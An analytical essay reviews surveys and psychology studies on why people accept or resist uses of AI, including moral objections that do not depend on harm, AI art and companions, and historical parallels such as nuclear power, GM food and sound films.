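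Using a driverless taxi may reassure people more than using a chatbot does, because it teaches them more about the risk they fear. Most people's main fear about a driverless taxi is probably that it will crash, and an uneventful ride is some evidence against that. Someone who gets a good recipe from a chatbot learns nothing about whether criminals will use AI to imitate their child's voice. If the chatbot does an hour of their work in a minute, they may become more worried about their job. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026.

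One survey shows how much personal experience can differ from judgements about society. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* reports that 500 American adults were asked in October 2025 whether they agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. An AI interviewer then asked what they had been thinking about. Among people who considered only the effects on individuals, 62% agreed and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who considered at least some effects on society, such as lost jobs or threats to privacy, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

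People sorted themselves into these groups, so their opinion of AI may have shaped how they thought about it. Still, the result suggests that more use has not reduced concern because people can have years of good experiences with a chatbot without changing their minds about what AI will do to everyone else.

### What people count as AI

Many people do not recognise the AI they already use. In December 2022, Pew asked Americans six questions, each with several options, about which everyday technology used AI. About two-thirds recognised it in fitness trackers that analyse exercise and sleep, but only about half recognised it in email spam filters. Just 30% answered all six questions correctly. In late 2024, Gallup and the technology organisation Telescope found that 99% of Americans had used at least one of six common kinds of product containing AI in the past week, including navigation apps,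 weather apps and streaming services. Nearly two-thirds did not realise they had used AI.

Most of Second Raven's respondents were thinking of generative AI tools like ChatGPT or Google's Gemini when they answered. Others had in mind virtual assistants, search algorithms, fitness trackers or medical tools, and some were thinking of a future technology unlike anything they used. Similarly, Pew found in February 2026 that chatbots were the most common answer when Americans named the first type of AI that came to mind.

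Concern about AI jumped in 2023, possibly in part because people had begun to picture different systems. Pew's 2021 question described programs that recognise speech or pictures, which might have made people think of a voice assistant or a phone that sorts photographs. By the summer of 2023, many were probably thinking of ChatGPT. Someone could have become more concerned about "AI" without changing their mind about any system they already knew.

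None of this proves that people stop calling a technology AI once they accept it. Each recognition survey covers a single point in time, and many people may never have thought of a spam filter as AI. Researchers would need to ask about the same systems over many years to show that people stop using the label.

The label "AI" also cannot fully explain opposition. Pew's respondents in 2025 knew they were being asked about AI, and most still wanted it to play a role in weather forecasting. But the label may matter in closer cases, such as generative AI that adjusts a video game's difficulty.

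All three processes could make people more accepting of chess engines. Players have seen these programs for decades, have found that human chess survived them, and usually call them engines rather than AI. Researchers could test how much the name matters by describing the same program to half of a sample as "a chess engine" and to the other half as "an AI that plays chess", then asking both halves whether players should be free to use it.

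## Moral objections that do not depend on harm

Some people object to AI art, AI companions and legal AI because they think a machine should not do these jobs, however well it does them. Experience can correct a mistaken fear of AI, but it does not address this objection. People who object on these grounds seem to be a minority, and psychologists disagree about whether they really disregard harm or only think they do.

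### How surveys measure moral opposition

Moralization turns a preference into a judgement of right and wrong. Someone who gives up meat because they think killing animals is wrong may mind a great deal if a friend orders steak, while someone who gives it up to lower their cholesterol probably won't.

Asking people whether AI is moral does not reveal much about whether their objections depend on harm. Verasight's *Most Americans land in the middle on whether AI is moral* reports that 36% of 1,000 Americans leaned towards "immoral" in early 2025, 25% leaned towards "moral" and 39% chose neither. Some of the 36% may have meant only that AI does harm, and they might change their minds if the harm stopped. Psychologists therefore look for consequence insensitivity, which means still opposing a practice when assuming that it is safe and beneficial.

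The usual questions come from research on other controversial practices. Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016), in *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food in the United States*, asked Americans whether they agreed with four statements about genetically engineering plants and animals:

- They do not oppose it.
- It should be illegal no matter how large the benefits and how small the risks (consequence insensitivity).
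- Allowing a little of it is as wrong as allowing twice as much (quantity insensitivity).
- It would be wrong even in a country where everybody thought it was fine (universalism).

Of the 803 people who gave consistent answers to the first two statements, 64% opposed genetic engineering, and 71% of these opponents wanted to prohibit it whatever the risks and benefits. Another 56 people said they did not oppose it but thought it should be illegal regardless. The researchers excluded these 56 people, whose answers suggest that the second statement confuses some people.

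Some surveys ask about principles without mentioning benefits. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) measures principled opposition to autonomous weapons by asking, for example, whether using them is morally unacceptable. But someone could agree because they expect such weapons to kill the wrong people, which is an objection based on harm. The paper acknowledges that its questions are less suited to testing opposition that depends on results.

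The questions can also miss moral objections. Jauernig, Uhl and Waldhof (2023), in *Genetically Engineered Foods and Moral Absolutism*, distinguish people who ignore consequences completely from people who think consequences are only part of what matters. An illustrator might think it wrong to train an image generator on artists' work without permission, yet accept it if the same system could cure a disease. A test of consequence insensitivity would not detect this moral objection.

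### Moral opposition to AI

In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) looked for these attitudes to AI in four sets of studies. They first analysed 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024, and found that the headlines moralized AI about as much as they did vaccines and genetically modified organisms. Another version of the paper adds that moral language surged after the launches of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E. The headlines show how journalists wrote about AI, which may differ from what readers thought. A headline can also condemn a technology because of the harm it does.

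The next studies asked representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. The share who opposed a use outright ranged from 6% to 44%, depending on the use. The paper describes these opponents as few, which is fair for 6% but less so for 44%. Most opponents showed consequence insensitivity, quantity insensitivity and universalism. If that was true of the least popular use, at least 22% of Americans objected to it and said no amount of benefit would change their minds. For the use that only 6% opposed, the figure could be as low as 3%.

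Opposition to chatbots seems to differ from opposition to other uses of AI. An early version of the paper covered art, companionship, legal AI and chatbots, and most opponents of each use except chatbots disregarded risks and benefits. People who object to chatbots may therefore be more open to evidence than people who object to AI art. That fits the worries people raise about chatbots, which concern harm from scams and harm to jobs and privacy.

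People who moralized AI typically gave practical reasons when the researchers asked them to explain their views. The researchers take this as a sign that the moral reaction comes first and the reasons later. But people who oppose AI because they think it does harm would also give practical reasons, so these explanations fit either account.

To test behaviour in the last study, the researchers went back to earlier participants, 75 days later in one case and 573 days later in the other, and gave them a grading task in which using AI would benefit them. People who scored one standard deviation higher on moralization used AI 42% less. If scores follow a bell curve, someone one standard deviation above the average scores higher than about 84% of people.

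This is better evidence than another questionnaire, because people gave up something by refusing. The long gap also makes it unlikely that they were trying to be consistent with their earlier answers. It does not prove that moral views caused the refusal, since people who moralize AI may also trust its answers less or have less practice with it. The task also measured whether people adopted AI rather than whether they found it acceptable.

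### One factor and many averages

Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues found that a single latent factor best described how people moralized different uses of AI. This seems to conflict with Eriksson and colleagues' finding that average ratings differed widely between uses, since one general attitude would seem to produce similar ratings for every use.

A latent factor is something researchers infer from correlations between people's answers rather than measure directly. For example, pupils who do well in algebra also tend to do well in geometry. A single factor, mathematical ability, could explain that correlation even if the geometry exam were much harder for everyone.

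The same is true of opinions about AI. The table shows three people's invented ratings of two uses, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

| Person | Drafting emails with AI | Romance with an AI robot |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 6 | 3 |
| Ben | 5 | 2 |
| Carla | 4 | 1 |
| Average | 5 | 2 |

Anna is one point above the average for both uses, Ben is exactly average and Carla is one point below. A single number for each person (+1, 0 or −1) therefore describes all the differences between them. Adding it to a use's average gives every rating in the table:

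rating = average for the use + the person's general attitude to AI

Factor analysis of this kind uses the second term, each person's distance from each use's average, so the three-point gap between emails and romance does not affect it. The factor describes which people object but does not explain why one use has a lower average than another.

The average can also stay the same while the correlation disappears. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla had rated robot romance 1, 4 and 1. Its average would still be 2, but someone's rating of emails would no longer help predict their rating of romance, so one factor could not describe both.

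A single factor can fit people's answers best and still leave much of the variation in them unexplained. The factor also need not be moral, since someone who distrusts AI companies, or expects AI to make mistakes at everything, would also rate every use low. Only the answers in which people say they would oppose a use regardless of its consequences suggest a moral attitude, so the case for a "generalized moral sentiment" depends on taking those answers at face value.

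### Work that people want to keep for humans

Moral objections are much more common for some uses than for others. *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes a survey in which Simon Friis and James Riley asked 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations. Respondents were asked whether AI should do each job with its current abilities, and then whether it should if it could do the job better than people and at a lower cost. Automation had majority support for 30% of occupations in the first case and 58% in the second.

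Much of the resistance therefore depends on how well AI performs, but support for automating the work of clergy, childcare workers and therapists hardly changed. Friis and Riley also measured moral repugnance with seven statements. *Morally Repugnant AI?* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026) quotes one of them: "No matter how advanced AI becomes, this job should remain off-limits to machines." About 12% of occupations were off-limits in this sense.

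That share is uncertain. Each occupation received only about 25 ratings, and Friis and Riley classed an occupation as repugnant only if its average rating was above the midpoint by more than chance would explain, so they may have missed some. A bigger problem is that an AI can still cause harm when it is better and cheaper. An AI that does a therapist's job for less is more likely to put therapists out of work, and a respondent could reject it for that reason.

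People also accept AI for some tasks within a job and reject it for others. Downes and colleagues asked academics and communications professionals which tasks they gave to generative AI. One lecturer would use it to get the key points for a lecture but not to write the whole lecture, because "that wouldn't be my contribution". A marketer would use it to make infographics but not pictures of products for sale, because customers need to trust the pictures. The lecturer's objection is about authorship, while the marketer's is partly about harm, since a customer could buy something that looks nothing like its picture.

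*Why (not) use AI?* (2025) sorted people's reasons for accepting or rejecting particular uses. In some explanations, people weighed benefits and drawbacks, while in others they appealed to a rule, such as that human interaction is better. Rules appeared in 30% of the explanations about an AI elementary school teacher and 22% of those about an AI lawyer, and they seemed to be more common for less acceptable uses. The most common moral value was care, meaning compassion and a dislike of other people's pain, so many of the moral objections were about harm.

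### Art and writing with an AI label

Games that disclose AI content tend to sell less well, but those games may also be worse. Experiments can keep the work the same and change only whether AI use is disclosed.

In *Humans versus AI* (Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues, 2023), people saw paintings that were all made by AI but randomly labelled as human-made or AI-made. They liked the paintings more when these were labelled human-made, and found them more beautiful, more profound and worth more. *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (Horton, White and Iyengar, 2023) found a similar bias across six experiments with 2,965 people, even when people thought a human had worked with the AI.

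*AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (Porter and Machery, 2024) reports similar results for poetry. People rated poems lower when they believed AI had written them, but they rated poems AI had actually written higher than those of well-known poets for qualities such as rhythm and beauty. The readers were not experts and may have preferred the AI poems because those were easier to understand.

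People can rate work labeled as human above work labeled as AI because they favor humans, without marking down the AI work. *Human favoritism, not AI aversion* (Zhang and Gosline, 2023) compared advertising copy and campaign ideas from people and from AI. Learning that a human expert was involved raised people's ratings, but learning that AI was involved did not lower them.

People can rate a work lower and have no moral objection to it. A collector may pay less for a print than for an original painting without thinking anyone should ban prints. One explanation for the gap is that people value work more if they think somebody struggled over it.

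Effort may also explain why people sometimes judge the user as well as the work. *A Costly Co-Pilot?* reports four studies with 1,219 participants in three countries. Participants judged people who used AI for a task to have lower moral character than people who did the same task without it, and the paper attributes this to the belief that the AI users had made less effort. Judging someone's character is closer to moral disapproval than judging their work. It could also lead people to hide their use of AI, and others might then call them dishonest.

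Chess players value effort too. They condemn using an engine during a game, which replaces the player's own effort, whereas using one for analysis leaves the player to make that effort in the next game. Nobody seems to have tested whether people think less of a player who prepares with an engine.

### AI companions and romance

People object to AI companions for at least two reasons. One is that the relationship is unnatural, because love and friendship ought to be between people. The other is that it is deceptive, because the companion expresses feelings it does not have.

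Nearly everyone in Eriksson and colleagues' study called a romantic relationship with an AI robot unnatural, but only about a quarter called it dishonest. The study did not measure how many people would still object if the relationship were harmless.

Few people called the relationship dishonest, which may seem odd given how little feeling they think AI has. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, asked 975 Americans to rate 26 entities, including 14 AI systems. Respondents thought ChatGPT was about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock. They rated a robot dog highest for feeling among the AI systems, but still far below an ant. If most people are right, an AI companion that tells its user "I missed you" is saying something false.

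A user who knows that an AI companion has no feelings and treats the conversation as make-believe is not being deceived. The deception objection is stronger for users who believe the companion has feelings. Ladak and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which 10% of Americans believed ChatGPT was sentient, meaning that it could have good and bad experiences. A company could answer this objection by reminding users that they are talking to a machine, but that would not answer the objection that the relationship is unnatural.

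Moral objections to children using AI companions are hard to separate from fear of harm, especially since the lawsuits against Character.AI. A parent might think it both dangerous and wrong for a company to sell simulated affection to a 14-year-old.

The same survey has rare evidence on a game-playing program, Cicero, which Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy. People rated Cicero highest of any AI for its ability to plan and control itself, about level with a chicken, but gave it relatively little moral responsibility. Cicero is quite unlike a chess engine because Diplomacy depends on negotiating with other players, and the survey did not ask whether people found it acceptable. Still, the ratings suggest that people can think a program is good at planning without treating it as a moral agent.

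### Whether opponents believe in a harmless version

The main objection to this research is that people cannot easily imagine a harmless version of something they believe is harmful. Gray and Schein (2016) illustrate this in *No Absolutism Here* by asking whether child prostitution should be illegal no matter how great its benefits. Almost everyone would say yes. They would count as insensitive to harm under the survey question, even though they object because child prostitution harms children.

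Gray and Schein also reanalysed the data on genetically modified food. Perceived risk predicted support for restrictions more strongly among people who wanted to ban the food regardless of consequences (a weight of 0.56) than among other opponents (0.41). If these supposed absolutists ignored harm, their views on regulation should have had little to do with how risky they thought the food was. Disgust, which Scott and colleagues had stressed, made no significant difference among them once the analysis included risk and anger.

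This is not conclusive because, as Scott and colleagues point out, people who already oppose a food may come to believe it is dangerous.

*Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?* reports five studies of people who had agreed that the food should be banned no matter what. Many had misunderstood the question or could not give a valid answer. When the researchers clarified the question and screened out people who could not answer it, the share of absolutists fell almost to zero. Most opponents were willing to welcome the food when the researchers helped them imagine a world in which it was safe and useful.

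*Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food in the United States, France, and Germany* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2025) found that 93% of opponents in France and 87% in Germany were insensitive to consequences, even higher shares than in the same researchers' earlier work. But repeating a question in more countries cannot show that people understand it as the researchers intend.

The AI surveys rely on the same kind of question, so the share of opponents who truly disregard harm could be much smaller than "most". The grading task partly addresses this problem by showing that the attitude affects behaviour, but people might avoid AI in the task because they believe using it does harm. A better test would describe a safe and useful AI companion, check that respondents accept the description, and then ask whether people should be free to use it. If opposition stayed high, there would be a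 much stronger case that the moral objection does not depend on harm.

### Whether moralizing AI is reasonable

Even if some people do oppose AI on principle, whether they should is a separate question. The psychologist Michael Inzlicht, whose laboratory ran the moralization study, is critical of them. In his introduction to Oldemburgo de Mello's *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (2026), he calls AI a "normal technology" and complains that people hold strong opinions which they sometimes refuse to examine. In *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), Oldemburgo de Mello accepts that opposing AI on principle could be reasonable but questions whether it is, given what people know about AI and about how moralization works.

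The case against moralizing is that it makes mistakes hard to correct. Someone who opposes legal AI whatever its effects would keep it from a tenant who cannot afford a lawyer, even if its advice were excellent and the tenant would be worse off without it. Someone who opposes it because it is inaccurate would change their mind once the advice was good enough.

Many respectable moral views do not depend on consequences. Most people would not want courts to convict an innocent person even if doing so prevented a riot. Refusing to give up a principle in exchange for benefits is therefore not irrational in itself. The merit of such an objection to AI depends on whether the particular use breaks a principle worth keeping.

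Some objections to AI art pass this test better than others. An essay from the Prindle Institute, an American ethics centre, compares preferring human-made work to buying fair-trade coffee or union-made goods. The buyer wants to support a certain way of making things and may have no complaint about the product. This is a good reason to choose a human illustrator but a weaker reason to stop other people from using an image generator, just as buying fair-trade coffee does not commit anyone to banning other coffee.

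People who object that AI companies used artists' work without permission go further, because they are accusing the companies of wronging someone. Their objection also depends on how the companies obtained the work, so they could reject one image generator and accept another whose developers had paid for all their training material. They might say in a survey that no benefit would change their minds, yet still change their minds if the artists had agreed.

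## Earlier technologies accepted in one use and resisted in another

Chatbots are too new to show whether objections to them will last for decades, but some older technologies have longer histories. People welcomed a few of these in one use and protested against them in another. Because the technology was similar in both uses, something else must explain the different reactions.

### X-rays and nuclear power

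Doctors began using X-rays within months of their discovery in 1895, and power companies began selling nuclear electricity in the 1950s. Both can expose people to ionising radiation, which damages cells and can cause cancer. In the late 1970s, *Rating the Risks* reported how four groups ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. Paul Slovic reprinted the rankings in the journal *Science* in 1987.

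| Group | Rank of nuclear power (1 = riskiest) | Rank of X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| League of Women Voters | 1 | 22 |
| Students | 1 | 17 |
| Members of a business club | 8 | 24 |
| Experts on risk | 20 | 7 |

The groups were small, with only 15 experts, but the public and the experts clearly disagreed. The public worried about a rare disaster. Almost 40% of respondents gave answers implying that nuclear power would kill more than 10,000 people in a disastrous year, and over a quarter implied at least 100,000 deaths. A US government study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths. That figure excludes later deaths from cancer, and a review committee concluded that the study had understated its uncertainty, so the public was not necessarily wrong to expect more deaths.

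Nuclear power scored at or near the extreme on every feature that makes people dread a danger or feel they don't understand it. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) suggest that people associated it with nuclear weapons. Opponents also saw little benefit in it, because they thought other energy sources were adequate. Slovic and his colleagues did not consider these fears irrational, since experts disagreed about the chance of an accident and had been wrong about radiation before. They cite doctors' past use of radiation to treat enlarged tonsils. People went on trusting X-rays despite that medical mistake.

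Measured harm does not explain the difference either, since medical radiation is not harmless. A computed tomography (CT) scan combines many X-rays into a detailed image. *Projected Lifetime Cancer Risks From Current Computed Tomography Imaging* estimates that the 93 million CT scans Americans had in 2023 will eventually cause about 103,000 cancers. A group of United Nations agencies and governments estimated in 2005 that up to 4,000 people could eventually die from radiation released at Chernobyl, the worst accident at a nuclear power station. Both figures come from models, not all cancers are fatal, and scans also save lives. *Subjective Perception of Radiation Risk* (Freudenberg and Beyer, 2011) notes that estimates for scans can be too high if they ignore that many patients are already ill and may die of something else first.

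People tend to accept radiation from medical X-rays more readily than radiation from nuclear power, but they do not necessarily consider X-rays safe. In a 1970s survey of 181 administrators, 85% called X-rays at least somewhat dangerous. *The perception gap* (Slovic, 2012) attributes the difference in acceptance partly to trust in the people who manage a technology and partly to direct personal benefit. A patient receives both the risk and the benefit of an X-ray, whereas a nuclear power station supplies a whole region and the people living nearby bear most of the risk.

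Freudenberg and Beyer describe a study in which 68 patients who were candidates for radioactive iodine treatment rated radioactivity on a scale from 1 (positive) to 5 (negative). On average, they rated radioactivity in general 3.5 and radioactivity in their treatment 2.7. Over the following years they became more positive about the treatment, largely because they were satisfied with the outcome, but stayed negative about radioactivity in general.

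Personal benefit cannot explain every reaction to radiation. Radon is a natural radioactive gas that seeps into houses. It benefits hardly anyone and nobody manages it, yet Slovic reports that the public sees it as a much lower risk than nuclear power. People may worry less about radon because it is natural, or because they have nobody to blame for it.

American support for nuclear power has both fallen and risen. According to Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.*, 57% of Americans favoured it in 1994, a majority opposed it in 2016, and 61% favoured it in March 2025. Gallup suggests that energy prices influenced these changes. If familiarity were the main influence, support should have risen more steadily. People are also less willing to have a plant built in their own area. In March 2026, Gallup found that 45% favoured this and 53% opposed it, although support had grown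 from 34% in 2001.

### Gene technology in medicine and food

Since 1982, people with diabetes have been able to use insulin made by bacteria that carry a human gene. Genetically modified (GM) foods reached European shops in 1996, but within a few years supermarkets were withdrawing them.

The European Commission's Eurobarometer surveys covered both uses. Gaskell (2000), in *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union*, reports the 1999 survey of 16,082 people. Respondents said whether each of seven uses of gene technology was useful, risky and morally acceptable, and whether society should encourage it. Four yes-or-no answers allow 16 combinations, but only three were common:

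- Supporters thought a use was useful, safe and moral, and wanted to encourage it.
- Risk-tolerant supporters agreed, except that they thought it was risky.
- Opponents thought it was useless, risky and immoral, and did not want to encourage it.

The table covers the four uses that were also in the 1996 survey. The percentages are shares of the people whose answers matched one of the three combinations.

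| Use | Supporters, 1999 (%) | Risk-tolerant supporters, 1999 (%) | Opponents, 1999 (%) | Opponents, 1996 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic tests for inherited diseases | 51 | 41 | 8 | 7 |
| Medicines | 40 | 47 | 13 | 9 |
| Crops | 34 | 33 | 34 | 21 |
| Food | 22 | 25 | 53 | 39 |

These figures overstate how decided the public was, because they exclude more than half of the people interviewed, who left a question about GM food unanswered or gave a less common combination of answers. The 53% who opposed GM food were only 24% of the whole sample.

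Most people who supported GM medicines thought they were risky, so perceived risk alone does not make people reject gene technology. The medicines benefited patients, but the early GM crops mainly benefited farmers and seed companies and gave shoppers little they could notice. In group discussions in ten countries, people asked why anyone needed to change food when the shops were already full of it.

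The survey's wording may have exaggerated the contrast. Its example of GM medicines was insulin for diabetics, while its examples for GM food included a longer shelf life and a different taste. A respondent who knew nothing else about either would have had good reason to think the medicines more useful.

### Whether moral doubt outweighs usefulness

In *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception*, Gaskell, Allum and colleagues (2004) report that judgements of usefulness and moral acceptability predicted whether people wanted to encourage a use more strongly than judgements of risk did. The standardised weights, which put every measure on the same scale, were between 0.5 and 0.7 for both usefulness and moral acceptability, and about 0.2 to 0.35 for risk.

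After the 1996 survey, the researchers described moral doubt as a veto, meaning that people who thought a use immoral would oppose it however useful it was. The 1999 answers are a poor test of this because few people thought a use was both useful and immoral. No sizeable group supported GM food while calling it either immoral or useless. Moral approval and usefulness both seem to be needed for support, and neither clearly outweighs the other. Some people may also have given whichever answers matched their general feeling about GM food, as people seem to do with technologies such as nuclear power.

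Gaskell and colleagues argue that Europeans rejected GM food mainly because they saw no benefit in it. They sorted people by their answers on whether GM food would benefit many people and whether it posed a risk to future generations.

| What people saw in GM food | Share of sample (%) | Opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit and no risk | 14 | 81% would encourage it |
| Benefit and risk | 18 | 52% would encourage it |
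| Risk and no benefit | 62 | 83% opposed it |
| Neither | 6 | Left out of the later analysis |

Support for GM food was 29 points lower among people who saw both a benefit and a risk than among those who saw only a benefit. So risk seems to matter more than one would expect from the small regression weights. But only about a third of Europeans saw any benefit, and convincing the rest that GM food was safe would not have given them a reason to want it.

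Unnaturalness also mattered, but many people supported GM food despite thinking it unnatural. Among opponents, 92% agreed that GM food was fundamentally unnatural even if it had benefits, compared with 57% of supporters. The survey asked about unnaturalness only for GM food and animal cloning, so it cannot show whether people thought putting a human gene in a bacterium was more natural.

Among people with one of the three common views, 81% opposed GM food in Greece, compared with 25% in the Netherlands. Greek campaigners had organised supermarket boycotts. Europeans had also just lived through the BSE (mad cow disease) crisis, in which officials had assured people that beef was safe. *Europe ambivalent on biotechnology* (1997) describes a widespread lack of trust in public authorities' ability to deal with people's concerns about gene technology. When British supermarkets withdrew GM products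 to protect their business, some shoppers took it as proof that the food had been unsafe.

The opposition lasted. Times Higher Education's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2005* reports that 58% of people with a clear view were opposed. Nanowerk reports that views on GM food were still entrenched in 2010, although the wider crisis of confidence in technology and regulation had faded. But European shops sold so little GM food that most people had few chances to get used to it, so these findings don't fairly test the effect of familiarity.

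### Recorded music at home and in cinemas

Some musicians objected to recorded music, including the bandleader John Philip Sousa, who warned in 1906 that music machines would discourage people from learning to play. But records spread music far more widely than concerts could, and musicians could earn money by making them. By the early 1920s, Americans were buying records in huge numbers.

Most cinemas, by contrast, had employed musicians to accompany silent films, from a single pianist to a full orchestra. After *The Jazz Singer* came out in 1927 with synchronised sound, a recording could replace them all. Cinema owners saved on wages and audiences heard actors speak, but the American Federation of Musicians, a union, says that about 22,000 theatre musicians lost their jobs. In 1929, when many cinemas had yet to convert to sound, its president, Joseph Weber, gave *Time* an estimate of 10,000.

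Weber thought that a union which opposed progress would destroy its own usefulness, so the federation appealed to the public instead. It placed advertisements in about 600 newspapers. One advertisement showed a robot plucking a harp beside a weeping muse and a howling dog. In 1930 the federation founded the Music Defense League, which spent over $500,000 on advertising in the United States and Canada, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Musicians Wage War Against Evil Robots*. The advertisements included a form that readers could send in if they opposed "the elimination of Living Music from the theatre".

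The union claimed that 1,785,229 people had joined its campaign to support cinema musicians within 60 days. Black Gate's *A Robot Has No Soul* (2018) questions whether this meant much, since people could support the musicians without giving anything up. Cinema audiences grew quickly in the first years of sound, so many of the people who posted the form probably went on watching films without an orchestra. Many video game players likewise say they oppose generative AI, but games that use it still sell.

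Musicians were mainly worried about work, although the advertisements were about art and soul. The New York branch, Local 802 AFM, picketed cinemas and printed 50,000 buttons. In a letter to the *New York Times*, it denied fighting "canned music" and said it wanted jobs back for people theatres had dismissed to increase profits. Musicians who gained from recording had less reason to object. Pessimists Archive's *When Hollywood Union Members Embraced Artificial Music* describes members of the union who welcomed the change, presumably because film studios paid them to record.

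The conflict continued after the dispute over cinema orchestras. In August 1942 the federation's next president, James Petrillo, called a strike against making records, because radio stations and bars were playing them instead of hiring musicians. NAB (1943), the broadcasters' trade association, printed Senate testimony in which Petrillo described a strike "against the machine" but also called the dispute an economic problem. The strike ended in 1944, after record companies agreed to pay a share of their earnings from records into a fund that hired musicians for free public concerts. Radio stations and bars continued to play records.

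### Video games and recurring panics

Parents and politicians have objected to video games since the 1970s, but mostly to particular games and players. Atari released a chess game for its home console in 1979, and there seems to have been no campaign against it. Arcades full of teenagers did meet opposition. The Texas city of Mesquite tried to keep children under 17 out of them unless a parent came too, and in 1981 President Ferdinand Marcos banned arcade games throughout the Philippines.

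In November 1982 the US surgeon general, C. Everett Koop, said that children were becoming addicted to video games. The next day he said that this was a personal opinion with no scientific evidence behind it. In 1993 the US Senate held hearings on violent games such as *Mortal Kombat*, in which players can tear out a defeated opponent's heart. The industry responded with age ratings. California banned the sale of violent games to minors in 2005, but the Supreme Court struck the law down in 2011.

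By 2015, about half of American adults played video games. When Pew asked that year whether people who play violent games are more likely to be violent themselves, 40% agreed and 53% disagreed. Pew did not ask this in the 1990s, so the result cannot show how far the fear of violent games had faded since then. Some governments still restrict games. In 2021, China limited children to three hours of online play in a normal week.

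The evidence of harm is weak. Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein (2019) studied about 1,000 British teenagers and found no link between playing violent games and the aggressive behaviour their carers reported. In 2020 the American Psychological Association concluded that violent games had a small link with outcomes such as yelling and pushing, but that there was not enough evidence to blame them for violence.

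*The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, by the psychologist Amy Orben (2020), argues that fears about new technologies follow a pattern. A new technology becomes popular with children, and adults begin to worry. Politicians ask scientists for answers. The scientists have no general theory of how technology affects children, so they start again from nothing, and before they can reach a conclusion, a newer technology arrives and adults worry about that instead. Orben's examples include a 1941 study in which Mary Preston, an American doctor, concluded that more than half of the children she examined were addicted to crime stories on the radio and in films.

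Orben mainly complains that research is slow and repetitive. The pattern suggests that a fear can fade without anyone having shown that it was unfounded. It does not prove that every worry is mistaken, and false alarms about radio and games are little help in judging whether a chatbot can harm a lonely teenager.

Critics often treated enjoyment of these technologies as a reason to oppose them. Koop and Preston both took children's enthusiasm as a sign of addiction. Adults may therefore want to restrict an AI companion because a child enjoys it.

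### Expected losses and the charge of irrational fear

In *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016), the Harvard scholar Calestous Juma examined about 600 years of disputes over technologies such as coffee, margarine, tractors, recorded music and GM crops. Juma argued that people usually oppose a new technology because they expect to lose income, status or a way of life, and seldom just because it is new. He thought opposition especially likely if the losses would come soon and the benefits later, or if a few people would gain while many shared the risk. American dairy farmers, for instance, fought margarine because it competed with butter, and some states passed laws requiring sellers to dye it pink.

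The cinema musicians fit this account very well. They accepted records while records earned them money, and fought recorded sound when it took their jobs. The account also helps explain why shoppers opposed GM food, since they faced a possible risk while farmers and seed companies got most of the gains. But if a loss can be anything from a wage to a way of life, almost every objection involves one, and no case could prove the theory wrong. The theory is more useful when researchers identify in advance who will lose and predict that those people will object most. It does not explain why so many non-musicians joined the Music Defense League.

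Historians have also questioned whether resistance comes from an irrational fear of machines. Eric Hobsbawm's *The Machine Breakers* (1952) made this case about the Luddites, English textile workers who destroyed machinery between 1811 and 1816. It described many such attacks as "collective bargaining by riot". Workers who could not legally form a union broke machines to put pressure on their employers. In Nottinghamshire, they often attacked the knitting frames of employers who cut wages or made shoddy goods, but left other frames alone. The knitting frame was more than 200 years old by then, so its novelty is unlikely to explain the attacks.

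Hobsbawm's argument works best for people with a definite grievance, such as the Luddites or the cinema musicians. It does not show that every fear is well founded. Koop had no evidence that video games harmed children, and many people who worried about GM food had no particular danger in mind. Each objection has to be judged separately, and a technology's later popularity does not show whether the objections to it were reasonable. Sound films succeeded, but the musicians were right to expect to lose their jobs.

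### Testing the explanations against the four cases

A good explanation should distinguish the accepted use from the resisted one. The table shows where each of the five explanations considered for AI does so.

| Accepted and resisted use | Harm | Usefulness | Enjoyment | Familiarity | Moral objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical X-rays and nuclear power | Fits perceived harm. **Fails** for measured harm | Fits in part. Patients benefit directly, but everyone uses electricity | **Fails.** Neither use is for fun | Fits in part. X-rays are older, but support for nuclear power has fallen as well as risen | Fits in part, through the association with nuclear weapons |
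| GM medicines and GM food | Fits in part. Many people accepted medicines they thought risky | Fits | **Fails.** People enjoy food more than medicine | Unclear. Few Europeans had much experience of GM food | Fits, but is hard to separate from usefulness |
| Records at home and recorded sound in cinemas | Fits for musicians, who lost jobs. **Fails** for audiences | Fits in part. Musicians gained from records but not from sound films | **Fails.** Both uses entertained people | **Fails.** People had known records for decades | Fits in part. The campaign appealed to art, but the public accepted recorded music at home |
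| Chess games and violent games for children | Fits perceived harm. Evidence of measured harm is weak | Fits in part. Adults may think chess educational | **Fails.** Children enjoyed both, and adults saw enjoyment as a sign of addiction | Fits in part. Chess was an old game, and some fears faded | Fits in part. Some people object to cruelty as entertainment |

Enjoyment doesn't explain any of the four cases, so it is unlikely to be the main reason people accept chess engines. Perceived harm explains them better, but only if we consider who is harmed. In 1929, for example, a cinema-goer and a violinist could have opposite interests in the same film's soundtrack, because recorded sound was replacing the musicians who played in cinemas.

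Four cases cannot show how often each explanation works. All four are famous because people protested, and historians pay less attention to technologies that nobody minded. The entries are also judgements made long afterwards, when it is easy to find an explanation that fits. A fairer test would predict which new uses of AI people will resist, and then check whether they do.
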